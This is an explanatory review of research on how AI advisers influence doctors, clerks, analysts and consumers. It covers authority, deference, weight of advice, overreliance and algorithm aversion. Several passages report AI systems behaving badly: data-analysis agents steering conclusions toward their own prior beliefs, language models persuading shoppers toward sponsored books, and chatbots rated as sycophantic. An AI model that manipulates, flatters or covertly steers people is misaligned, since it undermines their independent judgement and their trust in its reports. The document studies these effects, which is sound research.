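# The authority and influence of AI systems over human decision-makers

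## What does it mean for an AI system to have authority over a decision?

Doctors, judges, analysts and officials increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and private individuals consult chatbots about their health, money and work. In most of these settings a person still formally makes the choice and answers for it, and that person is the decision-maker. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy study how often the advice determines the decision anyway, and when people are right to let it.

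An early example is the system for scoring unemployed people that the Polish government introduced in 2014 at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. Jędrzej Niklas described it in *Poland*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that monitors automated decision-making. Job centre staff entered eight facts about each person at registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. They then held a computer-based interview and matched the person's answers to preset options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding a job. The system used 24 data points in all to calculate a score and put the person in one of three groups, which determined the help he or she could apply for. It put about two thirds of the unemployed in the group that received most of the resources. It put around 30 per cent in a group for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease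 or addiction, to whom the job centres in practice had little to offer.

Officially, the system only advised clerks, who could accept or refuse its results. Early statistics showed that they refused them in just under 1 case in 100. Niklas wrote that most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Admiration for the tool is unlikely to explain the low refusal rate, since 44 per cent of local job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work.

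Such a low refusal rate suggests that the score was determining the decision in place of the clerk. It does not prove this, because the record would look the same if clerks would have picked the same group in 99 cases out of 100 without the score. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others the score was one part of a wider assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted the outcome to what the unemployed person expected. The government ended the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified which data the tool could use.

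### Influence and deference

The Polish figures don't show how much difference the score made. An AI system's influence is the difference its output makes to what a person believes, wants, chooses or does. Measuring it means comparing what someone did after seeing the output with what the same person would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to estimate the difference.

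The definition is neutral. A weather forecast influences everyone who packs an umbrella because of it, and they are usually better off. Influence can also be unintended, although the philosopher Seth Lazar counts the ability to shape other people's beliefs, desires and options as a form of power.

Deference is narrower than influence. To defer is to adopt another's judgement because it is theirs, not because one has weighed the reasons for it. Suppose an AI system marks a faint shadow on an X-ray, and the radiologist looks again, sees the shadow and changes her diagnosis. The system has influenced her, but she has not deferred to it. If she cannot see the shadow and changes her diagnosis because the system is usually right, she has deferred, though doing so may be sensible.

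Automation bias is the unreasonable tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's mistaken correction, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the writer overlooks a misspelling that the program failed to mark. The Polish clerks may have shown some automation bias, but haste or fear of a supervisor would produce the same statistics, and a clerk can sign what the screen shows without believing it.

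### Epistemic, practical and de facto authority

A score that clerks almost never reject can naturally be said to have authority over them, though philosophers use the word in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) is a useful guide to these senses, although it is about the state, not software. One distinction is between authority over belief and authority over action. A doctor has authority over belief when her judgement about a diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe it. The encyclopedia's term for such a source is a theoretical authority. Others use the term epistemic authority, meaning a source in a much better position to know about a subject than the person consulting it, so that its word is a reason to believe.

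A practical authority issues directives that others have reason to obey. When a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to obey it, and most theorists hold that this duty comes from who made the rule, not from the merits of that particular limit. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described obedience as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". Joseph Raz, whose account has been the most influential, added that a legitimate directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, a view known as preemption.

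An adviser can have authority about the facts without having authority over what to do. A patient may have every reason to believe her surgeon that her knee is damaged and that surgery succeeds in most such cases. But whether to have the operation also depends on how she weighs pain, risk and months of recovery, and the surgeon has no special authority on that. A chatbot may give the same patient a diagnosis and a recommendation in one paragraph, in the same confident tone. The system's record may justify believing the diagnosis, but its medical accuracy doesn't support the way the recommendation weighs her interests.

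Philosophers also separate de facto authority from legitimate authority. A state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey its rules because many of them, or at least many of its officials, think it has the right to rule. Its authority is legitimate if it actually has that right. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber often say "legitimate" where political philosophers would say "de facto", meaning only that people accept the rule. An adviser has de facto authority when people follow it as an authority, whether or not it is entitled to be followed.

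An AI adviser can already have epistemic authority, but only on particular subjects and for particular people. A system that reads scans far better than a general practitioner may be an epistemic authority for the practitioner and the patient, but not for a specialist who reads scans all day. An AI adviser can also have de facto authority, whether or not it is a good source. The Polish score came close to this in many offices, but it did not fully fit the philosophers' definition, because clerks who followed it out of fear of their supervisors were obeying the supervisors rather than the score.

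If an employer instructs staff to follow an AI system's output, any legitimate practical authority belongs to the employer rather than the system. The staff may have a duty to comply, but they owe it to the employer. In Raz's account, a manager may decide what employees do at work, and her directive can override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. An instruction to follow a score would have the same limits. Consent, the classical ground for a duty to obey the state, does not usually create a duty to software either, since someone who installs a navigation app does not promise to follow its directions.

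### Deciding, recommending and framing

An AI system can affect an outcome by making a decision, recommending one, or framing the information behind it. A system decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment. It recommends when it offers an option or a score that a person can accept or refuse. It frames when it only chooses which facts a person sees, in what order and in what words. Influence over a decision-maker arises when a system recommends or frames, because a person still makes the decision. When a system decides alone, the open questions are who set it up and who can appeal.

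There are intermediate steps between recommending and deciding, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats them separately. Each participant saw three AI advisers' responses to eight everyday dilemmas. For new tasks, participants then chose which advisers, if any, they would consult, which they would allow to draft a message for review, and which they would allow to act on their behalf. Drafting is hard to classify because the person still approves the message, but the system chooses the wording.

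Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied employment caseworkers who have discretion over an algorithm that recommends places on job programmes according to each jobseeker's predicted risk of unemployment. She argues that even a perfect prediction might not produce the best assignment, because the people at highest risk of staying unemployed are not necessarily those whom a programme helps most, and the office has to weigh need against effect. In the terms above, the algorithm could be an epistemic authority about risk and still leave the caseworker something to decide.

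Selecting and framing are harder to notice, since they leave no recommendation to refuse. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) reports an experiment published in *Science* by a team led by Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and Chenyan Jia. The team built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension showed each participant either more or fewer of them. Participants who saw fewer felt warmer towards the opposing party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt cooler by 2.48. Asked afterwards, 74 per cent said they had noticed no impact on their experience. The shifts are small and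 concern feelings rather than decisions, but they occurred without anyone giving the participants advice.

In data analysis, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a multi-step task with some discretion, can run many plausible analyses of one dataset and report only one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given different beliefs tended, after exploring the data, to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers first measured what agents believed about a topic, then gave them identical numbers under different descriptions. The descriptions changed the agents' conclusions, and there was strong evidence that they shifted them toward the agents' existing beliefs. Those beliefs are rarely recorded with a decision, and a user who tries to correct for a bias may correct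 for the wrong one. An official who receives the finished analysis can question its conclusion but cannot see many of the choices behind it.

### Weight of advice

Acceptance rates like the one from Poland are easy to collect and hard to interpret, because they do not show what people would have done unaided. Psychologists who study advice between human beings have a design that partly solves this, the judge–advisor system. One participant, the judge, alone makes the final decision. The other party, the advisor, only supplies input, and may be a person or a machine. The judge first gives an estimate of some quantity, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. Researchers summarise the change as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves after seeing it:

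weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official estimates that 100 people will apply for a new grant. After seeing an AI system's forecast of 160, she revises her estimate to 148. She has moved 48 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the forecast, so the weight of advice is 48/60 = 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she adopted the forecast. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final estimate of 103 give a weight of 3. Researchers commonly drop such trials or limit the values to between 0 and 1.

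Whether a weight of 0.8 on the forecast means the official trusted it too much depends on how accurate she and the system were. If their errors are independent, and neither's estimates are systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the forecast a weight equal to her error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If her typical error is twice the system's, her error variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

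The design also requires a first estimate, but in ordinary use people often ask the AI system before they have formed one, so they may have no earlier view for the advice to change. Writing down a figure first may also make participants more reluctant to change it than they would be at work. Studies that drop the first estimate need a randomly assigned comparison group that does not see the advice, so that the difference between the groups estimates its influence.

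### Overreliance, underreliance and judgement calls

Researchers need to know when a system was wrong to say whether people follow it too much or too little. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Researchers have to count both together. If a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who accepts every answer makes 10 mistakes, all from overreliance. Someone more critical, who catches 5 of the 10 wrong answers but also rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, relies less on bad advice but makes 14 mistakes.

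The term "overreliance" presupposes a right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out that research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly assumed one exists, while AI systems are getting better at tasks with checkable answers and leaving experts with the rest. Much of the remaining work involves judgement calls, where the evidence leaves several options equally defensible. For example, one analyst might measure a farm's success by yield per hectare and another by yield per unit of cost, and neither would be wrong. If an AI system persuades one of them to use the other's measure, it has influenced the analyst, but the analyst has not over-relied on it.

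Researchers can measure such influence by choosing at random which option the adviser favours. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports an experiment by three researchers from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant analysed data and delivered a policy recommendation with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The task contained five open decisions, including how to measure yield, which farms to count and whether to recommend keeping the programme. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would lean towards. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not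 know it had been assigned.

The coin flip removes the analysts' own preferences from the result. Let p be the share who would choose option A unaided. If they ignore the agent, those who prefer A match its lean half the time, and so do those who prefer B, so the overall rate is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. Apart from sampling error, any rate above 50 per cent is due to the agent's influence. On the four analytical decisions, analysts matched the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time, which means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose option A when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned the other way.

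The same reasoning applies to matters of taste, which also have no right answer. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* describes a Princeton University study in which 2,012 people each chose a book from a real catalogue, with one title in five secretly designated as sponsored. Persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored title, to 61 per cent, so many of those readers would otherwise have chosen a different book.

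Asking people directly what influenced them would be easier, but it works badly. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary of the farming experiment, starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that people's reports of their reliance give an incomplete picture of influence.

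Randomising the advice also has limits. Researchers must be able to set the adviser's leanings, which rules out most systems already in use. The method gives an average for a group, so it cannot show whether a particular analyst would have chosen differently. It also cannot separate persuasion from deference, because an analyst who weighed the agent's case and found it convincing counts the same towards the 86 per cent as one who simply went along.

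## How does an AI system gain influence over the people who rely on it?

The farming experiment showed that an AI agent can shift experts' choices, but the coin flip could not show why they went along. Other researchers have found that a system's influence depends on its past successes, the effort of checking its answers, how it words them, when it enters the decision and the rules of the office. Several of these factors usually operate at once. Office rules can give a system influence even when its users do not trust it, as seems to have happened with the Polish score.

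### Track record

People who cannot inspect how an AI system works have to judge it by its results, starting with the ones they can check. Suppose a tax adviser tests a chatbot on questions she could answer herself. It gets them right, so she begins to rely on it for questions outside her field, where she cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. This would be safer with a human colleague, who would usually say when a question was beyond her knowledge. A chatbot may answer the hard questions as readily as the easy ones, so the adviser gets no warning that its success on the questions she could check may not carry over.

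*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a model whose accuracy they knew little or nothing about. Participants judged the model by whether it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure of, and that agreement affected how much they relied on it. This is a weak test, because a model can pass it by sharing a person's confident mistakes, and it gives little evidence of how the model performs on difficult cases, where people most need help. The effect changed once the researchers told participants how accurate the model was overall.

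People also seem to give more weight to how often something succeeds than to how much they gain or lose. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments, with 1,351 participants and real payments, on how people learn whom to trust when advisers disagree. In the first, experienced participants tended to advise others to take the option that was better most of the time, even where it was worse on average. For example, an option that gains £1 nine times out of ten and loses £20 the tenth time usually makes money, but it loses an average of £1.10 per try. If people learn about advisers as those participants learned about options, they will overrate an AI system that is usually a little helpful and occasionally disastrous.

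There is no sign that successful predictions raise people's expectations more when they come from a machine. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people judged identical sequences of successful and failed predictions attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when participants believed the forecaster was human.

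A system may also gain influence from the reputation of the firm behind it, which the system itself has not earned. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the research, notes that people may judge the firm's expertise as well as the AI adviser's. In one retirement-investment task, how much participants used the advice depended partly on how expert and trustworthy they thought the firm was.

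### The cost of checking

Even someone who knows that a system makes mistakes may have no good reason to look for them. Checking takes time, and it pays only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. If p is the believed chance of error, L the loss and c the cost of checking, a person who weighs these things will check when

p × L > c

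Suppose an undetected error by an AI system costs $100 and checking its output costs $8. A user who believes the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time expects a check to save her $5, so she reasonably skips it. If the true error rate is 12 per cent, a check would save $12 on average, and she loses an average of $4 each time she skips one. Her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of the error rate is wrong. She would gain from checking only if she believed the error rate was above 8 per cent, so raising her estimate from 5 to 7 per cent would not change her behaviour.

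She can make the same mistake even if her belief about the average error rate is accurate. Suppose that 70 of every 100 cases are easy for the system, with an error rate of 2 per cent, and 30 are hard, with an error rate of 12 per cent. The overall rate is then 5 per cent, as she believes. If she checks nothing, she loses 500 over the 100 cases. If she checks everything, she avoids that loss but spends 800. The cheapest policy is to check only the 30 hard cases, which costs 240 and leaves an expected loss of 140 from the easy ones, for a total of 380. To do this, she has to know which cases are hard for the system, and these may not be the ones she finds hard.

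The calculations so far assume that a check catches every error. If it catches only two in three, checking a hard case saves 8, the same as it costs, so the user has no reason to check. Skipping checks also makes it harder for her to correct her belief about the error rate, because she then learns of an error only if it causes visible trouble. If she notices a third of the system's errors, she will think a 12 per cent error rate is 4 per cent.

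Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the suggestions were easy to verify and when a correct answer earned more money, and the difficulty of the maze also made a difference. This counts against the idea that people accept bad advice simply because they are credulous, since a bonus would not make a credulous person more sceptical. But anyone can confirm a route out of a maze by tracing it, while few checks on a legal summary or an economic forecast are as conclusive, and the person doing them may not know when to stop.

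The formula also implies that people will scrutinise a better system less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. This can happen without anyone being irrational or misjudging the system. In the example above, someone who knows that the error rate is 12 per cent checks every case and makes no mistakes, while someone who knows that it is 5 per cent checks nothing and makes 5 mistakes in every 100.

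Few people make this calculation consciously, and boredom or fatigue can stop someone from checking even when it would be worthwhile. Still, the model is useful because it separates overreliance caused by a false belief about the system from overreliance caused by the effort of checking. Telling users the true error rate would help correct a false belief, but it would not help a user who already knows the rate and finds checking too much effort.

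### Presentation

A colleague who is unsure tends to pause, hedge or suggest asking someone else, and listeners give less weight to what she says. A language model can produce a wrong answer in the same fluent, orderly prose as a right one, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of knowledge will be misled when the answer is wrong.

An AI system can have less influence over people when it expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The gain in accuracy depends on the system hedging its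 wrong answers more often than its right ones, because otherwise people would learn to ignore the hedges.

Style affects how people rate advice even when they do not know its source. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) showed participants three pieces of advice on the same financial problem, written in the style of an expert, an AI system and an online community. The expert style was ranked first by 47.4 per cent of participants, the community style by 29.1 per cent and the AI style by 23.5 per cent. In the group that saw no source labels, 47.8 per cent still ranked the expert style first. A language model can write like an expert without having an expert's knowledge. However, participants' full rankings agreed only weakly with one another, and ranking a piece of advice first does not mean a person would act on it.

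High ratings for an adviser are poor evidence of its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and they more often stated an opinion and justified their recommendations. Participants rated them as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also as more sycophantic, meaning quicker to agree or flatter. Yet donations did not differ measurably between the three groups. This may be because people have firmer views about what to give to charity than the analysts in the farming experiment had about how to measure yield.

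### Order and drafting

A person who sees an answer before forming her own tends to start from it and adjust, usually by too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. It can happen even when she has plenty of time and no special trust in the source, because the first answer draws her attention to evidence that supports it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read scans with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the system's agreed with it less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The sample was small, but the result suggests that weight-of-advice studies, in which participants also answer before seeing advice, understate the influence of a system that people consult before they have thought about the question.

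Drafting gives a system influence because the user begins with a finished text and has to find reasons to change it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue that side in their posts, and a later survey found that their own opinions had moved towards it. Saving effort would explain why they accepted suggested sentences, but the change in opinion suggests that people come to hold some of the views they express with an assistant's help.

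An AI system that lists a person's options can determine which ones they consider. A housing officer who asks how to deal with a tenant in arrears, and is offered a repayment plan or an eviction notice, may weigh the two carefully and choose freely between them without ever thinking of the hardship fund. In the experiment on X feeds, most participants noticed no effect from the reordering, which suggests that people seldom detect this kind of influence, although the experiment concerned feelings rather than decisions.

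### Pressure at work

Work pressure mostly makes it harder to check an AI system's output. If a queue of clients nearly doubles the effort of a check, a clerk may skip it even if she knows that the system is wrong 12 per cent of the time. A target for the number of cases closed per day has the same effect. Experiments on time pressure show less uniform effects, however. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds were useful, and people who tended to overrely on the system used the assistance differently from those who did not. Time pressure therefore probably does the most damage among people who already check too little.

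The effect of pressure also depends on who bears the loss. The loss in the worked example was 100, but a clerk who puts an unemployed person in the wrong group does not lose the training place herself. Suppose she bears only 20 of the 100, through the trouble of handling a complaint. Checking a case with a 12 per cent error rate then saves her 2.4 on average. That is less than the check's cost of 8, so she will skip it, however bad this is for the client.

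Rules about justification can widen the gap further. An office may let staff accept a recommendation with one click but require written reasons for an override. If writing the reasons and risking a supervisor's questions is a burden of 25 to the clerk, and accepting a wrong score is a burden of only 20, she will accept a score she is certain is wrong. She does not believe the score, so she has not deferred to it in any sense. Niklas's account of the Polish job centres fits this pattern well.

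Making a system's recommendation the default does not always change decisions for long. In 2011 the US state of Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail at first, but that they later drifted back towards their old habits. Judges have more standing than job centre clerks, and giving a brief reason may have been little burden to them.

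Clients and patients can make it harder for a professional to disagree with an AI system. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State University study in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who asked an AI system for a second opinion. When the system agreed with Dr. Alex, participants found the assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to side with the system, or to consult it out of the patient's sight. But the study measured participants' impressions and did not test whether real doctors give way because of them.

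### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists long doubted that people would willingly take advice from a machine. Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that simple formulas often predict at least as well as trained clinicians. Later comparisons mostly supported him, yet professionals and the public still preferred human judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered an explanation in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as predicting from business students' applications how well the students would do. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts turned out, some saw how a human's did, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely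 to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The tasks included guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph and predicting how popular a song would be. Participants moved their answers further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Logg and her colleagues also asked academic researchers to predict the outcome, and the researchers expected aversion to algorithms.

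The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's had to take the advice without seeing how it performed. Schultze's conference talk, *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, describes aversion as appearing only when people have been able to watch the algorithm perform. The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and are disappointed by an occasional error. If that is right, a track record helps a system only while its failures go unseen, and users who seldom check will seldom see them. The two teams also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to stake their pay on one forecaster or the other, whereas Logg's could adjust their answers slightly towards the advice.

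Later studies have also measured whom people say they would rather ask for advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0, for AI advice, to 100, for human advice, with 50 as neutral. The overall average was 62.87. Only technology and software averaged below 50, at 46.08, and the preference for human advice was strongest on dating and relationships. The experiments in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* found that participants thought an adviser less competent when they learned that it was an AI system, but found no evidence that they thought less of its recommendations.

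Aydin and Malle suggest in *Dissociated Responses to AI* that people judge the content of advice separately from its source. In their two survey studies, an AI adviser persuaded participants as strongly as a human one. If so, both sides of the dispute over whether people are averse to AI advice could be right, since a question about the adviser would tend to bring out aversion and a question about the advice would not. Similarly, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI system or a human specialist.

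### Preferring human advice and following AI advice

In 2026 Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, published experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that measured both whose advice people preferred and whose advice they used. The Ukrainian news report *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), published by Ракурс, describes the procedure. More than 1,250 participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI system. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from one or the other at random, and could revise their decision, with real money at stake. Most said they preferred human advisers, but comparing their first and final decisions showed that they took AI advice into account as much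 as human advice.

Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more detail on two experiments run with Kappes, probably from the same series. In the first, 138 participants played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the second, 578 participants played 26 rounds. Participants in the first experiment mildly preferred a human to AI, with an average score of 56.78 on a scale where 50 was indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Their average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning they moved a little less than half of the way to the recommendation. The second experiment gave the same results.

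According to Ракурс, the researchers explain their finding by comparing advisers to learning materials. A student may prefer videos but learn more from a text. Similarly, distrust of AI affects which adviser a person would choose, but once she has a recommendation, she uses it if it seems helpful. The researchers add that attitudes to AI are worsening in Britain and the United States while more people turn to it for advice, and that young people both dislike it more and use it more than older people do.

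Participants with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they favoured, according to Musso (2024), a conference abstract under the same title. The abstract nevertheless concludes that preferring an adviser and using its advice are independent of each other. It would be more accurate to say that mild preferences, which most participants had, made no detectable difference. The random assignment matters too, because outside the laboratory people choose whom to ask, and someone who dislikes AI may never see its recommendation. Many people already consult AI, though. In a survey of 836 British retail investors cited by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), 54 per cent had used AI to get information about investments and 43 per cent would use it when deciding where to invest.

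Kappes and colleagues warn, based on their experiments, that disliking the technology does not protect people from its mistaken or biased recommendations. The same result means that people who cannot afford a financial adviser can benefit from a good system without liking it.

Other evidence is less favourable to AI advisers. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It separates people who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" when people have to decide. Kappes's participants also had to decide, but human and AI advice influenced them equally, so that result may not extend to every kind of choice. Investment may be a favourable case for AI because it involves numbers and money, and the preference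 ratings suggest that people mind a machine's advice much more in matters of love.

A weight of 0.43 is a little below the 0.5 that would be best if adviser and participant were equally accurate and their errors were independent, so equal influence is not necessarily excessive. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study by researchers there and at the University of Pavia, and concludes that people more generally make less use of good suggestions than they could. The study's title describes people's use of advice as "adaptive yet suboptimal".

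### Who treats AI as an authority?

Some people may be readier than others to accept a machine's judgment. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy to find out who these people are. "Algority" is their name for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as epistemic authorities when they might otherwise defer to a human expert. They measured general trust in automation with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well", and belief that automation is perfect with statements such as "People have no reason to question the decisions automated systems make". They also asked respondents to choose between a navigation system's route and a friend's suggestion, and whether they would rather have AI or people judge a criminal case, conduct a job interview or assess a loan application.

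People who trusted automation more were more willing to see AI replace experts (a correlation of 0.26) and more inclined to expect AI to be reliable in delicate matters (0.22). Both links are weak, and trust in automation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in willingness to see AI replace experts. Belief in the perfection of machines was related to the same answers, somewhat more weakly.

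Milella and Cabitza stress that people tend to defer to AI in high-stakes situations such as criminal justice, but their correlations differ little between high and low stakes. Trust in automation correlated at 0.18 with preferring AI judgement in criminal cases, at 0.16 with preferring it for loans, and at 0.16 with following the navigation system. More surprisingly, respondents who attached more importance to obedience, tradition and order were slightly less willing to have AI judge criminal cases (−0.11). Respect for authority in general does not seem to extend to machines, although the correlation was tiny and statistically significant in only one scenario.

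The survey cannot show whether trust leads people to accept AI as an authority, because it recorded attitudes at one moment and nobody in it took any advice. Preference did little to predict use in the London experiments, so respondents who preferred a human judge might still follow an AI system's recommendation. The sample was also unusual, because Milella and Cabitza began with computer science students at their own university and asked participants to recruit others. More than 60 per cent of the respondents were under 26. They answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were new to most people.

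## How much does AI advice change people's judgement when it is wrong?

Milella and Cabitza surveyed attitudes, but other researchers have given people advice on questions with known answers and controlled whether the advice was right. They can measure how many mistakes the advice causes by comparing people who could get wrong advice with people who got no advice. Most of their participants were members of the public paid a small fee to complete a study online.

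### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions with tempting wrong answers. They adapted these from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people think beyond their first idea. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

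In the main study, 359 people answered seven such questions at a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on every question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give the right answer, and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give a wrong one.

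The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have made the same tempting mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, but it is an average over all the questions with a faulty chatbot, including those on which participants never consulted it. They consulted it on 52.8 per cent of these questions. If the chatbot had no effect on the rest, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they did consult it (14.3/0.528). By the same calculation, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

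The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so participants with it averaged about 51 per cent, still slightly better than those without it. At these rates, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions before people did better without it. The threshold is this high partly because the questions were hard for people working alone, which limited how much wrong advice could lower their accuracy.

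Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with a chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without one. Confidence did not fall measurably among people who happened to get more questions on which the chatbot was wrong. In a later experiment that asked for a rating after every question, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

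Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keep thinking about the result. Across all their experiments, with 1,372 participants, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender.

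That conclusion is premature, because these experiments, like the farming experiment, could not distinguish people whom the advice persuaded from people who just went along with it. Following the advice could also be reasonable, since participants did not know that the researchers had made the chatbot unreliable, and a person who finds such puzzles hard has good reason to think GPT-4o is better at them. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is not inherently irrational.

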